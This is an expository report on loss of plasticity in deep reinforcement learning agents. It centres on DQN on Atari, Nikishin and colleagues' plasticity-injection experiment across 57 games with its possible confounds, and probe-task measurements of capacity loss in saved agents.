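# Loss of plasticity in deep reinforcement learning agents

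## What loss of plasticity is, and how a DQN agent learns

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn as training goes on. A network that has trained for a long time on changing data can learn a new task more slowly, or less well, than a network of the same architecture that starts from random weights. This differs from the usual experience with neural networks, where earlier training on a related task tends to help.

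The effect is especially common in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act by trial and error and the data it learns from changes with its behaviour. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups described the problem under different names, such as capacity loss, primacy bias and implicit under-parameterisation. The common term is now "loss of plasticity", where plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new data or new targets within a given amount of training. Much of the evidence comes from agents that play Atari games with an algorithm called DQN, and most disputes about the cause depend on details of how DQN trains.

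### Rewards, values and the DQN loss

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment (on Atari, the last few screen images), chooses an action (a joystick move or a button press) and receives a reward (on Atari, the change in score). Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the rest of the game, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

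DQN learns a value function. The action-value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent with accurate action-values has no need to plan, since the best action is just the one with the highest value. Accurate values also have to agree with each other from one step to the next, and the Bellman equation states how:

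$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, turns this equation into a training signal. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes in screen images and puts out one value per action. With the same settings on seven games, it beat all earlier methods on six. Training shrinks the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

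$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2\right]$$

The term Q(s, a; θ) is the network's prediction with its current weights θ. Everything before the minus sign is the target, the number that the prediction should match. In supervised learning, the targets are fixed before training starts, but in DQN, the target includes the agent's own estimate of future reward. This is called bootstrapping. The exception is a step that ends the game, where the target is just the reward.

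The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a delayed copy of the agent's network. If the current weights produced both the prediction and the target, every update would also change the target. DQN therefore keeps the copy fixed between periodic refreshes.

The agent also stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, rather than directly on its latest experience. Mnih and colleagues gave two main reasons for this. Consecutive game frames are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data, and random sampling mixes experience from many past policies. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of gradient updates per environment step. For standard DQN it is 0.25.

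### Frames, steps, updates and scores

The games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform with dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed common rules for evaluating agents on it. A standard run lasts 200 million frames. The agent usually repeats each action for four frames and makes one update for every four decisions, so a run has about 50 million decisions and 12.5 million updates. The table uses the default settings of Dopamine, an open-source implementation introduced in *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018).

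| | Game frames | Agent steps | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training run | 200 million | 50 million | 12.5 million |
| Span of the replay buffer | 4 million | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Time between target-network copies | 32,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Each update uses a batch of 32 transitions, and four new transitions arrive between updates, so an average transition is used in about eight updates before it leaves the buffer. Over a full run, the buffer's contents turn over 50 times and the target network is refreshed about 6,250 times. The shorter Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 agent steps on each of 26 games, and agents built for it often compensate with a much higher replay ratio. At a ratio of 16 updates per step, they make 1.6 million updates from the equivalent of two or three hours of play.

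Papers are not always clear about which frames they count. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent acts on. There are usually four game frames per training frame. In this report, "frames" means game frames.

Raw scores are not comparable between games, so researchers rescale them until random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, then summarize the whole suite in one number. A few games with huge scores can dominate a mean, while a median would not change if nearly half the games scored zero. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. With 57 games and three runs each, it averages about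 86 of the 171 scores. The IQM is still commonly used, and it is the main measure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). However, some games damage plasticity badly and others hardly at all, and an effect confined to a few games at either end of the ranking may not show up in the IQM, so results for single games matter as well.

### What keeps changing while the agent trains

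Non-stationarity is change during training in the data or targets a network has to fit. It can take three forms for a DQN agent.

Input non-stationarity means that the situations the agent sees change over time. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent whose best-rated action is to move left, so most of its training data comes from the left side of the screen. If the best-rated action switches to moving right, most of the data then comes from the right side. The replay buffer reduces these swings but cannot remove slower changes, because an agent that learns to survive longer sees later parts of the game that it had never reached before.

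Target non-stationarity is change in the value that the network should output for the same input. Suppose the agent scored 1 point in a stored transition. Early in training, the target network estimates the value of the best action in the next state as 10, so with a discount of 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Later, after the agent has improved, a refreshed target network estimates that value as 20, and the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. The target has nearly doubled, although the screen, action and reward are the same. A network that had fitted the old target perfectly now has an error of 9.9 on this transition, or about 98 when squared. Estimates of this size are ordinary in DQN, which clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1 and so allows values up to 100 at this discount.

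The true optimal value of that next state stays the same while the agent's estimate of it changes, so an agent that improves will keep shifting its own targets. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that this happens even if the policy and the inputs stay fixed. Experimenters can therefore study moving targets separately from changes in the agent's behaviour.

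Environment change is a change in the task itself, such as a new game, new rules or new physics. It does not occur in ordinary training on one Atari game, so researchers introduce it on purpose. Some games are harder to classify because they look very different as the player advances. For example, Asterix introduces new items, and James Bond changes with the player's progress. The rules of these games stay the same, so it seems best to count these changes as input non-stationarity.

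Researchers disagree about whether changing inputs or changing targets do the damage. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), one side points to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Their inputs cannot drift, yet they still develop dormant neurons, units whose activation has fallen close to zero relative to the rest of their layer. The other side argues that new targets for old inputs should in theory require changes only in the output layer, whereas new inputs may force the network to relearn its internal features. That argument holds only if the existing features still separate the states that now need different values, which DQN's training doesn't guarantee.

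Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, reproduced the combined drift of inputs and targets in a small demonstration. They trained an agent on the game Up'n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected states and computed how much reward followed from them, which gave a sequence of related prediction problems. A network that started each problem with fresh weights could fit it, but one that carried its weights from one problem to the next took longer and longer to reduce the error.

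### Putting a number on the loss

Lyle and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal definition. Let θₜ be the weights of a network saved at time t. Draw a random learning problem ℓ, called a probe task, and run an optimiser on it from θₜ for a set number of steps, which gives new weights θₜ*. Plasticity is a baseline b minus the loss that remains, averaged over many probe tasks:

$$P(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[\, \ell(\theta_t^*) \,\right]$$

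The baseline is the loss of a trivial strategy, such as always guessing the average target. The loss of plasticity over training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), where θ₀ are the initial weights.

Their probe tasks use states from the agent's own replay buffer as inputs. To make the targets, they pass each state through a randomly initialised network, multiply the output by 100,000 and take the sine. Because the multiplier is so large, even similar states get unrelated targets between −1 and 1. They then add the saved network's average prediction to every target. Without this step, fresh networks would have an unfair advantage, because their outputs start near zero while those of a trained agent have usually moved away from it. Training on each probe task lasts 2,000 steps and uses the same optimiser as the agent.

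These sine targets have a variance of about 0.5, which is also the loss from always predicting their mean, so b = 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that after 2,000 steps the saved network has a probe loss of 0.30 and the fresh one has 0.05. Plasticity is then 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.20 for the saved network and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 for the fresh one, a difference of 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25. A baseline of 1 would raise both plasticity values by 0.5 and leave the difference unchanged.

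The survey by Klein and colleagues has a broader definition that includes most of the earlier ones as special cases. A network trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data and loss function. Before each task, an intervention such as resetting some weights may alter the network. The loss of plasticity is the network's final loss on the last task minus that of a randomly initialised network trained only on the last task. With the same numbers, that is 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25, which has the same size as Lyle and colleagues' result but the opposite sign. The survey's sign is easier to read because a larger number means the network has lost more plasticity.

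Both results depend on the step budget. With ten times as many steps, the saved network might also reach 0.05, and the measured loss of plasticity would be zero. The probe also uses scrambled sine waves, which no agent ever has to fit. Lyle and colleagues accept that other targets could give other numbers, but defend random ones because nobody knows in advance what an agent will have to learn next. Other work, such as *AltNet* (2025), skips the probe and uses the agent's score as a stand-in for plasticity. People care about the score directly, but it can stall for many reasons besides lost plasticity.

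### Forgetting, exploration and network size

Catastrophic forgetting is the best known of the problems that resemble loss of plasticity. A network that forgets does worse on old tasks after learning new ones. In the classic demonstration, from 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits and then trained it to add two. After one round of training on the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. It learned the new sums readily, though, whereas a network that has lost plasticity would struggle to learn them.

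Poor exploration is harder to tell apart from lost plasticity, because it produces the same flat score curve. An agent cannot learn from situations it never reaches, however adaptable its network is. In the game Assault, Nikishin and colleagues found an agent stuck at around 2,800 points, where the game starts to require an action that had not mattered before. Giving the network fresh weights did not help. A performance plateau (a period when more training no longer raises the score) is therefore weak evidence of lost plasticity until researchers have ruled out poor exploration.

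A network may also be too small for its task. Comparing it with a fresh network of the same design controls for this, since being too small handicaps both equally. Lyle and colleagues point out that size alone does not prevent loss of plasticity, since a network with a billion parameters could represent a vast range of functions and still be untrainable if all its units were stuck. Nikishin and colleagues list size, along with the learning rate and the replay ratio, as having some influence on how fast a network loses plasticity.

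Training can also become unstable. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with controlled amounts of noise. In the hardest noisy settings, the main failure was instability in the bootstrapped learning, and gradual loss of plasticity was secondary.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

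Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, distinguish three ways a network can fail to learn. It may be unable to reduce its training error on a new task, it may reduce the error but need more steps, or it may fit the training data completely but do worse on data it has not seen. The first two are losses of trainability, and the last is a loss of generalisability.

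To study generalisation, Berariu and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of a dataset of small photographs and then on all of it. It ended up less accurate on test images than a classifier trained on the full dataset from the start. With one common optimiser, five to ten passes through the first half were enough to cause the gap, and phasing in the remaining data smoothly did not remove it. The pace of change may matter more than that result suggests, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found loss of plasticity to be less of an issue when the environment changes gradually.

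The two failures don't always occur together. In similar experiments, *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that modern networks generally kept their ability to fit the training data but still generalised worse, and that methods which protect trainability did not close this generalisation gap. Loss of trainability occurred mostly in small networks after prolonged training. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that a network cannot transfer anything to new data once its weights stop changing usefully, though it can also transfer poorly while still updating.

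The standard DQN network has three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, and training updates it 12.5 million times. One would expect trainability to suffer in a network this small that is trained for this long. An Atari agent also has no separate test set, because it plays the game it trains on. Partly for this reason, Lyle and colleagues chose a definition that measures how well a network can refit the inputs it has already trained on. Most of the Atari evidence is therefore about trainability.

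### Drivers and pathologies

Klein and colleagues sort the suspected causes into two groups. Drivers are features of the learning problem or the algorithm that cause plasticity loss. They are non-stationarity, properties of the game, a high replay ratio, and the use of a squared-error loss on large, moving targets. Pathologies are what researchers find inside a network that has lost plasticity. Its weights may have grown large, its feature rank (the number of effectively independent directions in the last hidden layer's outputs) may have collapsed, many of its neurons may be dormant, or the curvature of its loss landscape (how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights change) may have risen.

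In their survey, Klein and colleagues suggest a possible chain connecting the groups in agents like DQN. Large targets that keep moving produce large, unstable gradients, which inflate the weights. The inflated weights sharpen the loss landscape and bring on other pathologies, until the score suffers. Some links in this chain are less certain than others. If a network's feature rank falls while its score stalls, the low rank may have caused the stall, or both may follow from something else. Such questions remain open after five years of work. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still write that many metrics correlate with loss of plasticity while its causal mechanisms remain unclear.

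Drivers are easier to test because an experimenter can turn them up or down and see what happens, but the results still need careful interpretation. For example, Klein and colleagues conclude that a high replay ratio probably amplifies a loss of plasticity that has another cause. Agents with a high replay ratio lose plasticity badly, but Double DQN, a common variant of DQN, also loses plasticity at the ordinary ratio on games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders.

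## Performance plateaus in 57 Atari games, tested by adding fresh weights

Nikishin and colleagues found evidence that Double DQN loses plasticity on Phoenix and Space Invaders while studying why agents' performance plateaus. To separate lost plasticity from poor exploration, they gave trained networks fresh weights in the middle of a run, without changing the agent's behaviour at that moment, and compared the scores afterwards.

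### The prediction problems from Up'n Down

The work started from the Up'n Down demonstration, in which a network that kept its weights from one prediction problem to the next took longer and longer to fit each one. The network trained for 1,000 iterations on each of about 20 problems, one for each saved policy. The targets came from rewards the saved policies had actually collected, so the network never bootstrapped from its own predictions, and the data stayed fixed within each problem.

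The comparison network with fresh weights could fit every problem, so the late problems were not too hard for a network of that size. Exploration cannot explain the difference either, because neither network influenced its data. The remaining explanation is that the weights left by earlier training were a worse starting point than random ones.

The demonstration does not show that lost plasticity lowers an agent's score. The networks had about 20,000 iterations in total, while an Atari agent gets 12.5 million updates and might fit its late targets well enough even if it fits them slowly. An agent also only needs to rank its actions correctly, which it can do with inaccurate values. To find out whether lost plasticity limits the score, the experimenters had to intervene in a real agent.

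### How plasticity injection works

They called the intervention plasticity injection. The agent's network has five layers. The three convolutional layers form the encoder, which turns the screen images x into a list of features φ(x). The last two layers form the head, which turns the features into one value per action. At a chosen moment in training, the experimenters do the following:

1. Freeze the weights θ of the head, so that training no longer changes them.
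2. Draw new random weights θ′ for a head of the same shape, and make two copies of them, θ′₁ and θ′₂.
3. Train θ′₁ from then on, and keep θ′₂ at its random starting values.
4. Add the outputs of the old head and the trained copy, and subtract the output of the fixed copy.

The network's prediction is then

$$Q(x) = h_{\theta}(\phi(x)) + h_{\theta'_1}(\phi(x)) - h_{\theta'_2}(\phi(x))$$

Suppose the old head values an action at 10.0 and the new random head outputs 0.3. Right after the injection, the network still predicts 10.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 10.0. If the target value is then 12.0, the trained copy of the new head has to move from 0.3 to 2.3, which gives 10.0 + 2.3 − 0.3 = 12.0. The new head learns a correction, initially zero, to the old head's prediction.

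The encoder keeps training throughout. Gradients reach it through all three heads, so the old head's output can still shift when its inputs change, even though its weights are frozen. The experimenters do the same to the target network.

The number of trainable weights stays the same, since the trained copy has the same shape as the head it replaces. But the standard DQN network has about 1.7 million weights, roughly 95% of them in the head, so two extra heads increase the total to about 4.9 million.

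Nikishin and colleagues also tried injecting a whole new network, including the encoder. This gave the lowest scores of all the variants, presumably because the new encoder had to learn to process the screen images from scratch.

### Why the predictions have to stay the same

A DQN agent picks the action with the highest predicted value, so anything that changes the predictions changes what the agent does and what data it collects. Resetting the head, an older remedy, changes the predictions abruptly. The score drops, and the agent plays differently while it relearns, so it may reach situations it had never seen. Klein and colleagues mention that resets might help exploration by making the policy change faster and by shifting which actions the network overrates. If the score rises past its old plateau after a reset, the cause could be the fresh weights or the new experience.

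The subtraction keeps an injection from changing the agent's predictions, so the agent continues to play as before. Without the subtraction, the new head's random output would add noise to every value and could reorder actions whose values are close. In most games, leaving it out hardly changed the learning curves, but doing so weakened the effect in Yars' Revenge and made a significant difference in high-variance games such as Berzerk and Hero.

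The match holds only at the start. Once the new head has learned something, the injected agent plays differently from the original and sees different states, but these differences result from what it has learned.

To diagnose an agent whose score has stalled or slowed, researchers can add fresh weights to a saved copy, continue training both the copy and the original, and compare their learning curves. If the copy pulls ahead, lost plasticity was probably holding the original back.

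### Four games

The agent in the experiments was Double DQN, which builds its targets slightly differently from DQN. DQN takes the highest value that the target network gives to any next action, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network only to value it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

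Nikishin and colleagues trained this agent on 57 games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game. They injected fresh weights after 25, 50 or 100 million frames, or about 1.6, 3.1 or 6.3 million network updates. Agents can respond very differently, as in the following four games.

In Phoenix, the original agent's score stops rising, and injecting fresh weights doubles the final score. Injecting them earlier raises the score earlier, so the experimenters concluded that the agent had lost its plasticity by around 25 million frames, an eighth of the way through the run.

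In Space Invaders, the original agent keeps improving, but the agent with fresh weights improves faster towards the end. The timing of the injection makes no difference, which suggests that the agent does not lose plasticity until about 100 million frames.

In Assault, injection at any of the three times leaves the agent on its plateau at around 2,800 points, so the experimenters watched a recording of a high-scoring player. They saw that, at about that score, enemies begin to appear from the left and right as well as from above. Until then, the agent only has to shoot upwards, so it learns that shooting sideways is useless. They concluded that the plateau is an exploration problem.

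That conclusion is plausible, but they did not test it with an experiment such as making the agent explore more. DQN takes a small share of its actions at random, so the agent must sometimes shoot sideways by accident, though perhaps too rarely to learn from it.

In Robotank, the original agent's score rises steadily, and injecting fresh weights brings no benefit. This is a useful check, because if injection also raised scores in agents that were still improving, a gain would be weak evidence of plasticity loss.

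### The spread over all 57 games

The experimenters looked at the learning curves for each game and sorted the games into four groups.

| Effect of injection | Games |
|---|---|
| Consistent improvement (12) | Phoenix, Space Invaders, Alien, Asteroids, Breakout, Chopper Command, Enduro, Frostbite, Gopher, Surround, Wizard of Wor, Yars' Revenge |
| Minor improvement (18) | Amidar, Asterix, Atlantis, Bank Heist, Beam Rider, Berzerk, Boxing, Defender, Fishing Derby, James Bond, Krull, Ms. Pac-Man, Road Runner, Seaquest, Time Pilot, Up'n Down, Video Pinball, Zaxxon |
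| Negligible effect (24) | Bowling, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey, Pong, Skiing, Tennis, Battle Zone, Centipede, Crazy Climber, Freeway, Gravitar, Hero, Kangaroo, Kung-Fu Master, Montezuma's Revenge, Name This Game, Pitfall, Private Eye, Qbert, Riverraid, Solaris, Star Gunner, Tutankham, Venture |
| Negative effect (3) | Assault, Demon Attack, Robotank |

The clearest harm was in Demon Attack, while the losses in Assault and Robotank were small. Up'n Down, the game used in the opening demonstration, is only in the "minor" group, so a network can evidently become much slower at fitting that game's values without the agent losing many points.

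Over all 57 games, the injected agents' aggregate score was 20% higher than the score of agents given other mid-training remedies. These were resets, a softer form of reset that adds noise to the weights, and widening the last two layers. None of these three remedies differed significantly from plain Double DQN. Moving the injection earlier or later by a factor of two made little difference to the final interquartile mean (IQM).

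### Where the gain grows and shrinks

Earlier work had linked plasticity loss to high replay ratios, high learning rates, small networks and a lack of normalisation. If injection repairs lost plasticity, it should help most where the loss is worst. Nikishin and colleagues therefore varied each setting in turn, applied injection after 50 million frames, and measured the gain in IQM. The gain rose steadily with higher replay ratios, higher learning rates and smaller networks.

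They also tried spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value and so limits how much the layer can stretch its input. When they applied it to the second-to-last layer, injection still helped, but less. They suspect that the normalisation had already protected part of the head and that the earlier layers were still losing plasticity.

The results for replay ratio and learning rate are good evidence that injection helps by restoring plasticity. If it were just generally useful, there would be no obvious reason for its benefit to depend so closely on how intensively the network is trained. The result for network size is weaker evidence, because a small network may benefit more from extra weights anyway.

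Other checks narrow down what the fresh weights contribute:

- **Optimiser state.** The optimiser keeps running statistics about past gradients, and a new head starts without them. Clearing these statistics without adding new weights brought little benefit, and copying the old ones to the new head took little away. Most of the gain comes from the weights themselves.
- **Weight size.** Penalising large weights throughout training did not help. Of six penalty strengths, the best left the aggregate score about the same, and stronger ones damaged it. The experimenters said that they were puzzled by this.
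- **Automatic timing.** Injecting when the weights had grown to three times their initial size gave the same IQM as injecting at 50 million frames. Enduro reached that threshold after about 20 million frames, while Robotank had not reached it after 200 million.

The automatic timing result fits the per-game pattern, since Enduro benefits from injection and Robotank does not. This result does not show that large weights cause the problem, and the penalty's failure is some evidence against a simple version of that idea.

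### What else could explain the gains

The per-game percentages are probably too high. For each game, Nikishin and colleagues took the best score among the agents injected at 25, 50 and 100 million frames, to estimate what a well-timed injection could achieve. Taking the best of three favours lucky runs. Suppose injection had no effect in some game, and scores there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20%. The average of three runs would have a standard error of about 11.5%. The best of three independent averages would be about 0.85 standard errors above the true score on average, so the game would show a gain of about 10% by chance.

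Some of the 18 "minor" games may well show only noise, because the experiment used only three seeds and the games were grouped by eye. The tests of replay ratio, learning rate and network size avoid this problem because they use a single injection time.

The effect of the additional weights is harder to rule out. Injection keeps the number of trainable weights constant, but the frozen head still contributes to the output, so the whole network can represent more functions than before. The agent may therefore have plateaued because the old network lacked capacity, not because it had lost plasticity. Widening the last two layers during training did not help, which seems to count against this explanation, but the new units also disturbed the agent's predictions, so the comparison is confounded.

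Another experiment used a larger network from the start, with as many weights as the encoder, the old head and the trained new head combined. It reached about the same IQM as the injected agent. This result is consistent with size being all that matters, but also with larger networks losing plasticity more slowly. The comparison was originally about saving computation, and starting with the smaller network saved about 20 hours on one high-end processor.

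Resets disturb exploration, which injection avoids, but they don't add weights to the network as injection does. The strongest evidence for lost plasticity would be a game where both methods raise the score.

After a first injection at 50 million frames, injecting again at 100 and 150 million frames did not improve the IQM for a network of standard size, though it did help smaller networks. This is a little odd, because if heads simply wear out with use, the head injected at 50 million frames should eventually need replacing too. The experimenters suggested that one injection fixes most of the problem within 200 million frames. It may also be easier to learn a correction to a frozen head than to learn the whole value function, in which case part of the benefit comes from the frozen head. An average over 57 games could also hide gains from repeated injections in a few games, such as Phoenix,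 where the first head seems to have worn out early.

A network is not necessarily healthy just because injection has no effect. Injection renews only the last two layers, so it would not reveal a loss of plasticity in the encoder. If training has diverged and the old head outputs absurd values, the new head has to cancel them before it can do anything useful. Some games also leave no room for improvement. Double DQN nearly always wins at Pong, and it hardly scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

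Nikishin and colleagues called it "our best interpretation" that the injected agents learned further because the injection addressed plasticity issues, and they did not claim to have found the cause of the loss. Klein and colleagues make the stronger claim that a substantial improvement after injection confirms that plasticity loss was hindering learning. The more cautious wording seems right, since the experiment did not measure plasticity directly, for example by comparing the agent's network with a fresh one on the same probe task.

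### Plateaus with other causes

Two later studies give reasons to test for lost plasticity before blaming it for a plateau. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the average score of an agent's policy with the scores of the best 5% of episodes the agent had produced. A small gap means the agent has learned what it could from its experience, so exploration is the bottleneck, while a large gap means it has found good behaviour but failed to learn it.

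Across several tasks, the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy, both with DQN and with PPO, another common algorithm. This measure can exaggerate the problem, since the best 5% of any set of varied episodes will beat the average. Berseth therefore also used fully deterministic games, where the agent could in principle replay its best episode exactly, and still found a gap.

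In Montezuma's Revenge, one of Berseth's examples, DQN's average score stays near zero although it does much better in some episodes. Injection had a negligible effect on that game. Together, these results suggest that an agent can fail to learn from good experience for reasons that a fresh head does not fix. Berseth's measure could also have been used as a second test in Assault, to check whether the agent ever scored well above 2,800 points.

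Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found plateaus with nearly the opposite cause. Two of the co-authors, Clare Lyle and Will Dabney, had also worked on plasticity injection. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating its policy on that batch, and it limits how far each round can move the policy. On a simulated robot task, when this limit was too loose, the score leveled off while the policy kept jumping around a good solution without settling.

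When Beukman and colleagues loaded a stuck agent and tightened the limit, it immediately started improving again and reached the same level as agents trained with the tighter limit from the start. They added no fresh weights, so the network had been able to learn the whole time. These were PPO agents on a robot task, so the result doesn't explain the plateau in Phoenix. But the flat curves look alike, and the experimenters could identify the cause of theirs only by changing one setting in a saved agent.

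### The games that later work treats as affected

Later researchers often pick a handful of games that are supposed to lose plasticity badly, but their lists do not agree very well. The survey by Klein and colleagues lists eight, citing the injection experiment: Phoenix, Yars' Revenge, Surround, Seaquest, Alien, Enduro, Asteroids and Gopher. Seven of these come from the group with consistent improvement, but Seaquest was only a minor case. The list omits five other games from that group, including Breakout and Space Invaders, although the survey names Space Invaders elsewhere as a common example.

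The survey cites 2023 work on dormant neurons for Demon Attack and Asterix. Another list, from research on activation functions, contains Asterix, Enduro, Qbert, James Bond, Seaquest and Time Pilot.

The evidence for plasticity loss is strongest in Phoenix and Enduro. Injection clearly helped in both, and Enduro is also on the activation-function list. Qbert is doubtful because injection made no real difference there, and *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) reports that plasticity loss was not a significant issue in Pong or Qbert even at high replay ratios.

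Demon Attack is the most confusing case because many later papers use it as a standard example of plasticity loss, yet injection harmed performance there more than in any other game. The replay ratio may explain part of this. *FIRE* (2026) tested several ways of restoring plasticity in DQN agents with a high replay ratio on Asterix, Beam Rider and Demon Attack. Every method started from the same saved network and replay buffer, so earlier luck could not affect the comparison. Full resets did well, and plasticity injection did poorly.

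This finding comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, but it agrees with the original results, in which none of these three games was in the top group. If full resets help in these games because they restore plasticity, the loss is probably partly in the encoder, where injection adds no fresh weights. Resets could also have helped by improving exploration.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) also uses these lists. It tested Double DQN on Demon Attack, Phoenix and Breakout, with five runs each, and changed only how the agent samples its replay buffer, so that recent transitions come up more often. Scores improved in all three games, so something other than fresh weights can also raise the score in Phoenix. The change may have preserved plasticity, as the paper argues, or it may just have given the network more relevant data. The paper measured plasticity only in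 simulated humanoid robots, so its measurements cannot show which explanation is right for Atari.

### Whether anyone has repeated the test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the injection test on all 57 games. The only such survey is still the one from 2023, which used one type of agent and three seeds.

Researchers have used injection on other tasks, with mixed results. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it to agents that control simulated bodies from camera images. These agents have an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their value. The researchers injected each network separately to find out which one was limiting the agent's performance, and concluded that it was the critic.

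Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, studied tasks that change gradually, such as walking with a body whose mass drifts. When a simulated humanoid learned to walk this way, injection halfway through training did worse than methods that protect what the network has learned. They concluded that instability, more than a lack of plasticity, was the main problem in those settings.

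*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same reasoning but with resets instead of injection. Resets got large, fully connected networks past their plateau but did not improve large networks with most of their connections removed. The researchers took this to mean that the sparse networks had not lost plasticity. Resets can also change exploration, which could account for part of the gain in the dense networks.

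The Atari experiment would now be easier to repeat. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source code for more than 13 remedies, including plasticity injection, and tools to measure dormant neurons, feature rank and weight size during training. Its Atari example covers only one game, Demon Attack, with a different variant of DQN and 10 million training steps.

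## Fitting random targets from saved Atari agents

Plasticity injection tests an agent's ability to learn only through its score. Giving a saved network a probe task is more direct. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney did this with several kinds of Atari agent in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a year before the injection experiment. They called the problem "capacity loss".

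### Target-fitting capacity

Their measure is the error that remains after training on a probe task, which the 2023 definition of plasticity later subtracted from a baseline. If g is the network, f a random target function and θ′ the weights after training, it is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x)\right)^2\right]$$

They called this the target-fitting capacity. The name is a little confusing because C is an error, so a higher value means less capacity. Unlike Klein and colleagues' definition, this one does not subtract the error of a freshly initialised network.

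Lyle and colleagues used targets that do not depend on the network because the agent's own targets can be too easy to fit. In a game where rewards are rare, nearly all of the agent's targets are close to zero, so a network that can only output zero would pass the test.

Two networks can also give identical outputs but differ in their ability to learn. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), gives a small example built from ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Suppose that all inputs are positive, all first-layer weights are negative and all output weights are zero. Every unit then outputs zero and every gradient is zero, so training cannot change the network, whatever the target. If the first-layer weights are positive instead, the network still outputs zero everywhere, but its output weights receive a gradient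 and it can learn.

### Thirty random functions on the same images

In their first experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Instead of the usual labels, the network had to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. After a few thousand steps, they gave the small network new random weights and continued training the first network on the new outputs. They repeated this for 30 target functions.

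In small networks, the final error grew as the sequence went on. All 30 functions came from the same distribution, so the error on the first is the baseline for a fresh network, and the increase from there is a loss of plasticity. The images never changed, so changing targets can cause the loss even with fixed inputs.

The largest networks, with around a million weights for the 1,000 images, improved instead, as training on earlier functions helped them learn later ones. The size needed depended on the targets. Some of the larger networks that coped with smooth functions lost capacity on functions passed through a rapidly oscillating sine, which a network can only memorise.

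The experimenters chose the settings that needed the least compute to show the effect, and they found it easiest to measure on tasks that a fresh network could solve, but not trivially. The experiment therefore shows that plasticity loss can happen but gives little evidence about how common it is.

The standard DQN network for Atari has fewer than two weights for each transition in its replay buffer, while the MNIST networks that improved had about a thousand per image. By this measure DQN is closer to the small networks, although the comparison is rough because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

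### The saved Atari agents

Lyle and colleagues ran the Atari test on DQN and two other agents, QR-DQN and Rainbow. QR-DQN predicts the spread of possible future rewards instead of only the average, and Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN. They loaded the weights from a checkpoint, drew states from the replay buffer saved with it, and trained the network to match a randomly initialised network's outputs on those states.

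For all three agents, later checkpoints were on average modestly worse at fitting the random functions in most games. The number of training steps is given as 50,000 in the main text and 10,000 in the appendix. The appendix covers five games and the first 50 million frames, with five runs of each agent and ten random functions per checkpoint.

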